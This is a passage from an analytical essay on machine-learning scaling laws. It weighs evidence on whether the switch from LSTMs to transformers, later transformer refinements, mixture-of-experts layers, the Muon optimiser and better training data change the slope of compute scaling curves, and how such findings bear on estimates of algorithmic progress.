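The fits, which assume a floor of 1.9, gave exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach the easier of two loss targets and 29 times to reach the harder one. (In the first version of the paper, with targets of 5.3 and 4.4, the ratios were 6.3 and 26.) Extending the fitted lines to 2017 training budgets gives a ratio of about 77, which is somewhat above Sanderson's range and close to the estimate of 60, based on published results, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The three figures come from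 different tasks and methods, so they agree only roughly, but they are hard to reconcile with a gain that stays at 6 to 8 times for every budget.

To test whether later refinements also changed the slope, the team first undid them one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved by the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each step | Normalisation after it | 1.87× |
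| AdamW optimiser | SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Fixed sine waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm (simplified normalisation) | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate efficiency gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.43 times as efficient as this one. The fitted lines showed it to be only 1.33 times as efficient, although individual training curves gave 2.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

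The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. In a separate series, transformers trained with SGD scaled almost in parallel with those trained with AdamW, though SGD was less stable and its curve bent slightly at the start. These results agree with the Baidu study on optimisers and with Tay's finding that several modified transformers scaled much like the original. On the evidence so far, replacing recurrence with attention changed the slope of the scaling curve, while most later changes shifted the curve without changing its slope.

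### How much weight the runs can bear

The runs cover a narrow range of budgets, from 10^16 FLOPs, where the fit starts, to roughly 10^17, which the largest LSTM would have used at 40 tokens per parameter. Over that range, the fitted gain nearly doubles, from about 7 to about 14. A ratio of 29 requires an LSTM budget of around 10^18 FLOPs, so that figure appears to come from extrapolating the LSTM's line. The ratio of 77 corresponds to an LSTM budget of about 5×10^19 FLOPs, some 500 times that of the largest LSTM run.

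Gundlach and colleagues report a margin of only ±0.001 on the LSTM's exponent, but they fitted many points from the same few training curves, and those points aren't independent. They expect tuning, the floor and the choice of data to cause more error than the fitting. When they had a program choose the floor for each design, it chose a value near 1.9 every time, which makes it less likely that a wrong floor produced the whole difference. The LSTM's points also fit a straight line less well than the transformer's (an R² of 0.980 against 0.999), so its curve may not follow a single power law.

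The models are also so small that the embedding table, which has a row for each of the tokenizer's 50,257 vocabulary entries, holds a large share of their parameters. In the largest LSTM, which is 384 numbers wide, the table takes up about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving 6% for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer has 16 layers, and more than half of its parameters lie outside the table. As budgets grew, the transformers gained layers, whereas nearly all of the LSTMs' additional compute went into a wider embedding table. This could explain part of the difference in slope.

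Gundlach and colleagues tested whether a single layer was the wrong choice by training a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size and had an even lower exponent. Other studies support shallow LSTMs at this scale. Droppo and Elibol found that one layer for every 256 units of width worked best, and in the Baidu experiments four layers did slightly worse than two. Droppo and Elibol also added layers as their LSTMs grew, and the transformer still had the steeper slope. The single layer is unlikely to explain the whole difference in slope, but neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Droppo and Elibol tested a deep, well-tuned LSTM on text at a large budget.

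Tuning is a more serious problem. Removing dropout lowered the small LSTM's loss by 0.6. If the fitted LSTM law holds at such a small budget, matching that improvement by scaling alone would take about 8 times the compute, as much as the transformer's advantage at the easier target. Gundlach and colleagues concede that other settings may have similar effects. Researchers similarly long considered SGD much worse than Adam for transformers, until others found that small batches and high momentum (which carries part of each adjustment over into the next) close most of the gap.

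Gundlach and colleagues mainly reply that their transformer's exponent agrees with the one Porian and colleagues found with extensive tuning. This supports the transformer's slope, but the LSTM's slope has no equivalent check, and the comparison needs both. If the LSTM training recipe works less well as models grow, the LSTM's slope will look too shallow.

Two other choices may have biased the comparison in opposite directions. The LSTM's training signal went back at most 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn directly from relations across its whole 128-token window, which put the LSTM at a disadvantage. But 128 tokens is a short window, and a longer one might have widened the gap if transformers get much of their advantage from using distant text, as Kaplan's results suggest.

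Gundlach and colleagues tested how much a wrong slope would matter by making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed. The total efficiency gain they calculate for 2012 to 2023, 3,360 times in their main estimate, then ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. In the LSTM comparison, if the whole change falls on the LSTM's exponent, a thousandfold increase in the LSTM's budget would multiply the transformer's advantage by between 4 and 11, compared with 7 in the main fit. With an error of that size, the transformer's advantage would still grow with budget, but the forecast would be very uncertain.

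The case for a steeper transformer slope therefore rests on two direct comparisons, one in speech and one in text, and on a plausible mechanism. The older studies don't contradict it, because the Baidu team compared recurrent networks with one another and Bansal's team measured how a half-recurrent network's performance scales with data. The slopes seem more likely than not to differ over the measured range, but how much they differ and whether the difference continues at larger budgets are much less certain.

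### The slope test applied to 2017

If these slopes are right and very small changes in slope don't count, the slope test classifies past advances much as most researchers would, with the transformer as a fundamental advance and rotary encoding as engineering. If any change in slope counted, the transformer and four minor refinements would fall into the same category, because the retro and modern transformers have exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, a difference larger than the stated margins of error. Taken at face value, these exponents imply that the modern version's advantage grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute and doubles over seven orders of magnitude.

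The test would also have been hard to apply when the transformer was new. Over a tenfold range of budgets, its advantage changed by less than the effect of one badly chosen LSTM setting. Researchers in 2017 had better reasons to adopt the transformer, such as its translation results with a fraction of the training compute and its ability to process all the tokens of a text in parallel. They didn't need a scaling curve to see either of these.

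Even a firm result would not show which idea improved the slope. Attention is older than the transformer, and the translation network in the Baidu study already combined it with LSTM layers. The 2017 design added attention within a single text, removed recurrence and made deep stacks practical, all at once. To separate these changes, researchers would have to train LSTMs with attention, at several depths and with careful tuning, alongside plain LSTMs and transformers. The fitted lines give a 77-fold advantage at a budget of about 5×10^19 FLOPs for the LSTM. That is roughly an eightieth of the compute used to train GPT-2, so researchers could check the extrapolation directly.

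## Recent changes to the transformer that may alter its slope

Chen and colleagues report that two changes inside an ordinary transformer also make the scaling curve steeper, though both are much smaller than the move from recurrent networks to transformers. If they are right, a steeper slope is not a fair test of a deep insight.

### A normalisation step, and layers added late

Each layer of a transformer reads the running list of numbers that the network keeps for a token and adds its own result to it. In the usual design, the numbers grow from layer to layer, so each addition is a smaller share of the total and the late layers change the list little. Researchers call this the curse of depth.

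Chen and colleagues divide the stack into three roughly equal parts: a prelude, a core and a coda. Their boundary operator changes the running list h at the joins between parts:

h → Norm(h) + α·e

Norm rescales the list to a standard size, e is the prelude's output, and α is a weight that the researchers tune. After the rescaling, additions from the next layers have their full effect again, and those layers can also use the prelude's output directly. The operator adds no layers and very little arithmetic, so the network has the same number of parameters and takes almost the same number of FLOPs to train.

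The other change, model growth, starts with a shallower network and deepens it between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training. In the version that worked best, the training program copies the core's layers, stacks the copies on top of the originals and then trains them all separately. The largest model grew from 35 layers and 5 billion parameters to 53 layers and 7.4 billion parameters. Each token takes less compute before the growth, so the model can train on more text with the same total compute.

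The experiment compared eight families of models: a standard transformer, a deeper one, and six that combined the operator, growth and reused layers in different ways. Each family had seven or eight models, trained on fresh web text with budgets from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. The researchers tuned each basic architecture with up to 144 small runs. For each family, they then fitted the best ratio of tokens to parameters, when to grow the model (if it grew), and a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger.

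| Change to the standard transformer | Gain at 10^18 FLOPs | Gain at 10^20 FLOPs | Implied increase in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | 1.08 | 1.08 | none |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.4% |
| Operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 | 2.6% |
| Operator, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 | 4.0% |

The last column comes from the formula for the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The operator's gain rises from 1.12 to 1.25 over a hundredfold increase in compute C, so it grows as C^0.024, which requires an exponent about 2.4% larger. For the full combination, Chen and colleagues fitted the exponents directly and got 0.1168, which is 4.9% steeper than the standard transformer's 0.1113. With those values, halving the reducible loss takes about 380 times the compute instead of about 510.

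They present growth as the change with the largest effect on the slope, but the growing models in the table also contain the operator. Between the last two rows, growth alone raises the gain from 1.09 to 1.16, equivalent to an exponent only about 1.4% larger. The operator, a simpler change consisting of a rescaling and an addition, seems to account for more of the change in slope.

Chen and colleagues think both changes help because they let a model make better use of its depth, and the best models get deeper as budgets grow. To test this, they fixed the depth at 11 layers and increased only the width. The operator still helped, but its gain no longer grew with compute. They also converted the running list into a prediction after each layer and looked for the layer where it came close to the final prediction. At 10^20 FLOPs, this was layer 20 for the deeper transformer and layer 24 for the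 same network with the operator. It was layer 36 for the grown model, but that model also has more layers, so this is weaker evidence about growth than about the operator.

### Whether a tilt of a few percent is real

The gains in the table come from comparing models at equal loss, so they don't depend on the loss floor. Random variation is unlikely to explain the rise in the gain. Repeating a run of the standard transformer changed its loss by only about 0.0003. At the top of the range, the measured gain of 1.25 lowers the loss by roughly 0.01 more than a constant gain of 1.12 would.

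Tuning errors can easily be that large. When Chen and colleagues used the standard transformer's settings to train the small model with the operator, its loss was 0.0078 higher than with its own settings. With the standard settings, the operator still beat the standard transformer at every budget they compared, but the gain stopped growing with compute. A laboratory that reused its old settings would have concluded that the operator only shifts the curve.

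Tuning the baseline poorly can exaggerate a change in slope, just as tuning the new design poorly can hide one. If the researchers kept each family's settings constant as models grew, the looped and growing families looked better than they should have, because the standard transformer needs the largest reduction in learning rate at scale. The researchers tuned both the baseline and the new designs with unusual care, but no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment yet.

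The researchers also trained the 7.4-billion-parameter growing model on a more selective collection of web text, with about eight times the largest budget in their fit. The model's loss was 0.03 lower than they had predicted in advance.

This is good evidence that the growing model keeps improving beyond the fitted range, but weaker evidence about the gap between the two designs. Chen and colleagues compared it with an extrapolated line for the standard transformer, not a model trained at the same budget, so the gains of 1.8 at this budget and 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs are both projections. The forecast error is also large compared with the effect. If the reducible loss was about 0.75, as the smaller runs suggest, an error of 0.03 corresponds to around 40% more compute, while the predicted gain rises by only about an eighth between 10^20 FLOPs and this run. A standard transformer trained at the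 same budget might have beaten its forecast as well.

The paper's 7.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.3865 on CORE, a collection of 22 language tests. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 0.3852, although it took about 19 times as much compute to train. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the two models learned from different text and GPT-3's score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. The projected compute advantage over a standard transformer on CORE was only 2.5 to 3.5 times, so the remaining factor of about six would come from better text, better training methods and differences in evaluation.

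### Reusing layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Chen and colleagues compared looped models with models that had separate layers for each pass. The looped models needed 6% to 8% more compute at both ends of the budget range, so sharing layers raised the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. A looped model whose number of passes increased during training still reached a gain of 1.36 at 10^20 FLOPs, with no more parameters than the standard transformer.

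Looping helped much more when text was scarce. The team trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times over, which leads large models to memorise the text and predict new text less well. The best number of passes through the loop rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest, where looping lowered the loss by 0.11. It matched the best loss of larger unlooped models with 2.2 times less compute, even though the team had tuned those models to limit memorisation. With fresh text, the best number of passes stayed between one and two at every budget. Whether the advantage of looping grows with the budget therefore depends on the supply of text as well as on the design.

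*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, reports a steeper curve from looping even without growth. Its model runs the middle half of the layers twice, with about the same compute per token, parameter count and context memory as an unlooped model. Across four sizes, with up to 54 billion parameters outside the embedding, looping saved between 6.8% and 18.0% of training compute, equivalent to gains of 1.07 to 1.22. This appears to conflict with the finding that sharing layers only increases the compute needed. But Wang notes that the looped and unlooped models also differ in width, attention settings and the number of separate subnetworks in each layer. The result is therefore evidence for the whole recipe, and it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from looping.

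Looping also reportedly saves memory. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, by Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) at Meta, a looped model matched the reasoning scores of an unlooped model about twice its size, using the same training compute. Because both scores and compute were equal, the CEG is about 1, even though the looped model stores only about half as many parameters.

### Mixture-of-experts models

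Mixture-of-experts models replace a large part of each layer with many subnetworks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and activates only the few with the highest scores. With 64 equally sized experts and four active, each token uses a sixteenth of the expert parameters, so the model can have far more parameters than an ordinary, "dense" model that takes the same compute to train.

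Forethought describes a disagreement about whether this saving grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant factor of two, the largest of their supposedly scale-independent gains. By Forethought's account, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOPs, and *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) a sevenfold gain at 10^22. The gain grows with compute in both studies.

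*Towards Greater Leverage* finds, from over 300 trained models, that the gain follows a power law in both the compute budget and the activation ratio, the share of the expert parameters that each token uses. The gain also depends on the size of the experts, and the best range of sizes stays stable. To test their law, the researchers used it to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters, which reached the predicted gain of over seven.

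This helps explain why the published figures differ so much. A single number such as two describes, at best, one activation ratio, one expert size and one budget, so two studies can report different gains and both be correct. Using the best expert size at each budget will also give a larger gain than using a fixed size. But the estimates of 20 and 7 can't lie on the same rising curve, because the larger gain is at the smaller budget. Both studies show the gain growing with budget, but they differ on its size, and their dense baselines may differ as well.

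Mixture-of-experts models could tilt the curve much more than growth or the boundary operator do. If their gain were 2 at 10^20 FLOPs and 7 at 10^22, it would grow as C^0.27, which requires an exponent 37% larger. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a similar difference, 39%, between the transformer and the LSTM. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines numbers from two sources that disagree. But a gain that grew like this would contradict Liu and Gore's expectation that mixture-of-experts models shift the curve without tilting it.

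### Why tuning decides the verdict on optimisers

Developers have trained most large language models with the AdamW optimizer, which treats each parameter separately. Muon works on whole matrices of parameters. A proposed adjustment to a matrix usually changes a layer's output strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. The adjustment can be written as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe the directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which makes all the directions equally strong.

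Published results conflict on whether the benefit lasts as models grow. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reported a steady twofold saving for models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers and found no saving above 1.4-fold once AdamW was well tuned. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for small models nearly doubled AdamW's efficiency, so a claimed twofold saving could come entirely from a weak baseline.

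Wen and colleagues also found that the savings from Muon and similar optimisers shrank to a factor of about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A law they fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. But the savings grew when they kept the model size fixed and added more text. The apparent change in slope therefore depends on whether researchers enlarge the model, the data or both.

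*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same model shapes and found a steady saving.

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Layers | 32 at every size | 32 at every size |
| Tokens per adjustment | at least 400,000 | about 120,000 |
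| Muon settings changed with model size | learning rate | learning rate and weight decay |
| Muon's saving, smallest to largest model | 1.3–1.4, falling to 1.1 | about 1.4 throughout |

Weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero during training, is probably an important part of the explanation. Wen and colleagues adjusted AdamW's weight decay as models grew, but kept Muon's constant because the best value had not seemed to depend on model size in their smaller tests. Qiu and colleagues found that the best weight decay falls in proportion to width for all the optimisers they tested. Muon's advantage shrank with scale when they kept either its weight decay or its learning rates constant. Its saving at 1.4 billion parameters fell below a factor of 1.1 when they scaled both settings by a rule that suits AdamW.

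These errors matter because the differences in loss are tiny. With a compute exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to about 40% more compute, so the disagreement between a saving of 1.4 and one of 1.1 amounts to about 1.2% in loss. Qiu and colleagues checked their larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, which never improved the result. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues fully checked their predicted settings only for AdamW. The evidence for a steady saving is stronger on the narrow question of whether Muon's advantage must shrink as models get wider.

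Muon's saving may still depend on depth. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Qiu study, again found a steady saving when they increased only the width, but the saving shrank when they increased width and depth together, as developers normally do. This can't explain the earlier disagreement, since both of those studies used 32 layers throughout, but it leaves open whether Muon has a slightly worse slope than AdamW in practice. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a version of Muon, which shows that the method works at that scale but not how much it saves.

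Later comparisons have narrowed the question but not settled it. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted almost identical exponents, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. These fits don't include a floor on the loss, which makes small differences in slope harder to see. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a different change to Muon, a way of scaling its weight decay. It concludes that most of the apparent gain comes from a poorly tuned baseline, but that a small real advantage remains and grows with model size.

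There may be no general tuning rule that would settle such disputes. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tested over 200 rules for adjusting the settings of a combination of Muon and AdamW as batch size changes, and found that the best rule depends on the training task. A rule derived from language models did no better on an image task than leaving the settings unchanged.

The verdict also depends on whether researchers compare optimizers using equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image models. Muon reached a lower loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data. But on language, AdamW was ahead for the same training time, because the standard version of Muon spent more than half that time on its own calculations. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can keep this overhead below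 10%. In the 2026 paper, Muon was also harder to tune. Picking one of the tested configurations at random worsened its score on the study's measure of validation performance by 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

### Symmetry in models of atomic forces

A clearer case comes from chemistry, where neural force fields predict the forces on atoms from their positions. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network has the rule built into its structure. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026), cited by Wang, found that building in such symmetries changes the scaling exponents.

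In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, the size exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. This may explain why some symmetries would change the curve's slope and others would only shift it. Rotations in space account for three of the d dimensions. If a network no longer has to learn how forces change under rotation, d might fall from 20 to 17, which would raise the exponent from 0.20 to 0.24. Mirror symmetry halves the number of cases to learn but leaves d the same, so it would only shift the curve by a constant factor.

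This gain in slope comes from designing the network around a symmetry that physicists already knew about. It may be very valuable in chemistry, but it applies only to problems with that symmetry. Language has no equally simple rule that researchers could build into a model.

### Small tilts from familiar parts

Few people would call any of these changes a new paradigm. Transformers already normalised signals and fed early outputs into later layers before Chen and colleagues combined the two in their boundary operator. Researchers had been enlarging networks during training since at least 2015, and mixture-of-experts layers were in use by 2017. An increase in the exponent is not enough to show a fundamental insight, since adding a normalisation step in the right place could produce that increase.

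A change in slope can also matter less in practice than a shift. At the exponents Chen and colleagues fitted, compute must increase about 2.5 million-fold for the advantage of growth to double. That advantage would not reach the constant 2.01-fold saving reported for the modified Muon until budgets somewhat above 10^22 FLOPs. The two savings are relative to different baselines, and developers may be able to combine them, but a laboratory with a smaller budget that could adopt only one should prefer the modified Muon, which leaves the slope unchanged.

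Requiring a large tilt would exclude growth and the boundary operator, but perhaps not mixture-of-experts models, whose growing advantage could rival the transformer's. Small tilts might also accumulate. Chen and colleagues found that growth improved the slope by about the same amount with or without the operator, so the two effects seem to add up. If ten changes each raised the exponent by 2.4% and combined equally well, the curve would be 27% steeper. They might not, since Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to the transformer saved much less together than their separate savings implied. But if even some of the changes combined well, ordinary engineering could change the slope a lot without relying on any single insight.

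## What the record of past progress shows

Training experiments can compare a few methods carefully, but only at budgets that a research group can afford. The published record covers many more methods and much larger budgets. Since 2012, researchers have reported the size, training data and test results of hundreds of models, and several groups have used these reports to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given result has fallen. But the developers of those models didn't coordinate their work, so every estimate depends on assumptions about what else changed from one model to the next.

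### Compute needed for a fixed result

The most direct way to measure past progress is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the best model of 2012, as their target. According to Epoch AI, they re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

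Epoch AI objects that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the performance target. An early model can reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, so later algorithms seem to save little. If the target is hard, the same model might need an enormous amount of compute, and nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. In Epoch's analysis of about a hundred vision models, the estimated pace could vary by around a factor of ten depending on the target.

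This objection also bears on slope, because a steeper slope or a lower floor would produce a saving that grows as the target gets harder. Gundlach's runs show this pattern for LSTMs and transformers.

In historical data, however, few models perform close to any one threshold, so chance can produce the same pattern. The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the method to text. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another early transformer, halved every 14.9 months. The two targets covered overlapping ranges of loss, 2.79 to 2.93 and 2.87 to 3.06, so a difference in slope can't plausibly explain such different rates. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a more extreme case in his essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a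 fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

### One formula for 231 models

Ho was also one of the lead researchers on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose main method avoids thresholds by fitting a single formula to all the models at once. The team collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and added the date to the Chinchilla law:

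loss = (a/N^α)·e^(−p·t) + (b/D^β)·e^(−q·t)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and the constants p and q measure how fast algorithms improve. Each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(p/α) and the data by e^(q/β). The product of these factors is the yearly saving in compute. The main version omits the loss floor because it was poorly estimated and including it hardly changed the result.

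According to the final version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Extending the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 implies a reduction of about 22,000-fold. Over the same period, a halving time of 22 months would give a reduction of about 30-fold, and one of two months would give more than 10^16-fold. The researchers doubt the fast end of the range and point out that their data do not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain.

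This formula can't detect a change of slope because α and β are the same for every year and architecture, so algorithmic progress can only shift the curve. Since recurrent networks and transformers might scale differently, the researchers also tried three versions that treated the exponents differently, including some that let them change over time. These typically explained 88% to 91% of the variation in models left out of the fit, compared with about 91% for the main version. The researchers kept the fixed exponents because they did slightly better, but the record is too noisy to rule out changing ones.

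If the slope did change, the formula would attribute the effect to something else. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. As developers raise their budgets, transformers pull further ahead of the old trend, and the formula counts this as new algorithmic progress each year. The team's separate estimate for the transformer has the same limitation, because it assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by a constant proportion, about 5%. That assumption gave a gain of 8.4 times at 10^22 FLOPs and 9.6 times at 10^25.

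If transformers have a steeper slope, measured progress should be faster after 2017. The team found much faster progress after the start of 2017 than before it. But when they used other years from 2016 to 2020 as the dividing line, the difference was usually small, and they considered the test too weak to show a lasting change. They also fitted the formula to the 127 non-transformer models, but the result was too noisy to show whether those models had improved at all.

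### Separating compute from the calendar

Newer models tend to have better algorithms and more compute, which makes it hard to say which of the two lowered the loss. Suppose developers use four times as much compute each year, and the loss falls each year by as much as a twelvefold increase would achieve with an exponent of 0.05. Algorithms then account for the remaining factor of three. With a different exponent, the same yearly fall in loss implies a different split:

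| Assumed scaling exponent | Yearly compute saving credited to algorithms |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.6× |
| 0.05 | 3.0× |
| 0.06 | 2.0× |
| 0.07 | 1.5× |
| 0.09 | none |

Every row predicts the same losses for a series of models that follows the trend in compute. A regression can distinguish between the rows only if its data include models of different sizes from about the same date. Even then, it estimates the exponent correctly only if the large and small models used equally good methods.

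Parker Whitfill challenged that assumption in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* (2025). Ho concedes that his formula treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time, "which is clearly false". The resulting bias can be in either direction. If groups with small budgets publish mainly when they have found a more efficient method, small models look too efficient compared with large ones. The fitted exponent is then too low, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. If the richest laboratories also have the best methods, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low.

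Ho reports that, with Whitfill's correction, growth might be as much as nine times slower. Gundlach and colleagues say the correction reduces estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. These descriptions can mean very different things. If the total saving is ten times smaller, it is still about 2,200-fold, and the halving time lengthens only to about ten months. If growth is nine times slower, the halving time is nearly six years and the total saving is about threefold.

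### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the gain from each major innovation separately, using their own training runs where possible, and multiplying the gains to get a total for 2023. They estimated that a typical large training budget that year was about 1.3×10^22 FLOPs.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, in logarithmic terms |
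|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's recipe | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts models | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The 352 and the 3.7 come from splitting a single gain of about 1,300, which the team estimated by comparing the fitted lines for LSTMs with those for transformers that already had a good balance of size and data. The team then used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much of that gain a developer following Kaplan's recipe would have missed. An error in this calculation would change the first two rows but not their combined gain.

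The total depends much more on the LSTM's slope. According to the fitted lines, an LSTM would need around 1.7×10^25 FLOPs to match a transformer trained at the 2023 budget. That is more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment.

The paper's revision shows how much this matters. The first version gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure, although the measurements hardly changed. The LSTM's disadvantage rose at both of the loss targets given earlier, but the ratio of its disadvantage at the harder target to that at the easier one fell from 4.1 to 3.7. The transformer's advantage therefore grows slightly more slowly, and this difference compounds as the lines extend over many orders of magnitude.

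The sensitivity test described earlier held the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed. When the researchers changed the exponent without that constraint, the total ranged much more widely, from 17 to 2.16 million. This range is less informative because it includes curves that don't match the losses the researchers measured.

Gundlach and colleagues note that their total is within a factor of 6.5 of the regression's 22,000, and suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the difference. (They count the 22,000 from 2012, whereas the regression paper counts it from 2014.) This agreement is weak evidence for either number, because the regression's interval runs from about 30 to more than 10^16.

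The reconstruction is more useful for showing how strongly progress may depend on the compute budget. At 10^16 FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. By their figures, hardware would have improved 32-fold in the same decade under Moore's law.

### Progress relative to what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design and whose training compute grows exponentially each year. They assume that this design always needs half the compute of a dense transformer. Its advantage over dense transformers therefore stays constant, so algorithmic progress measured against them is 0% a year.

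Measured against LSTMs, the same models improve by about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as budgets grow. After five years, the models' advantage is more than 11 times what it was at the start, even though nobody has improved their design.

The rate changes again with a third reference. If the older models are transformers that follow Kaplan's recipe, the advantage of switching to Chinchilla's grows roughly as the square root of compute above 10^23 FLOPs. With compute growing about fourfold a year, progress would be about 100% a year.

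The 63% describes how the disadvantage of having stayed with LSTMs grows. It doesn't measure whether next year's models will have better algorithms than this year's, which is what forecasters usually want to know. The 0% is more relevant to that question, but it relies on the assumed constant factor of two. If the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, as other studies have found, progress relative to dense transformers would also be positive, again without any new invention.

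### How much came from better data

The regression can't separate better algorithms from better training text, since both let a model reach a given loss with fewer tokens. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) separated them by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first collection, OpenWebText, contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, contains pages from the wider web that a trained program selected as the most useful.

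They then trained different combinations of recipe and data at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and six years of improvements in recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

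Multiplying the separate compute savings from newer recipes and newer text gives 44-fold, but the newest recipe with the newest text improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold in total. The gains therefore overlap when measured in compute. Patel and Han call them mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores, but effects can add up in scores without the compute savings multiplying. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among changes to the model. Multiplying the savings from each change, including the switch from LSTMs, gives 21.7-fold at the easier loss target, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

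All of the recipes Patel and Han tested are transformers, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which is the change that most probably altered the slope. They also warn that 10^19 FLOPs is an extremely small budget by current standards and that they tuned little besides the learning rate. They think recent model research was probably valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, for example by preventing instability and memory shortages. An experiment with small models would show little of this benefit.

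Better data may also matter less for larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, whereas a large one can take in much more material and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times, which helps less than fresh text of lower average quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, makes a stronger claim, which implies that filtering eventually does harm. If so, some of the 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOPs would disappear at the compute used to train leading models.

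Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training collections at larger budgets, from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs. Most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the comparison's creators claim a tenfold gain for their own new collection. These results are compatible with a gain that shrinks as compute grows, but they don't establish it, because the collections and tests differ from Patel and Han's.

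How datasets rank also depends on the test. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, which includes research papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. They attribute this partly to the test, OLMES, which contains English questions that such material does little to help models answer. The ranking might well be different on a test of programming.

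### What forecasters make of the record

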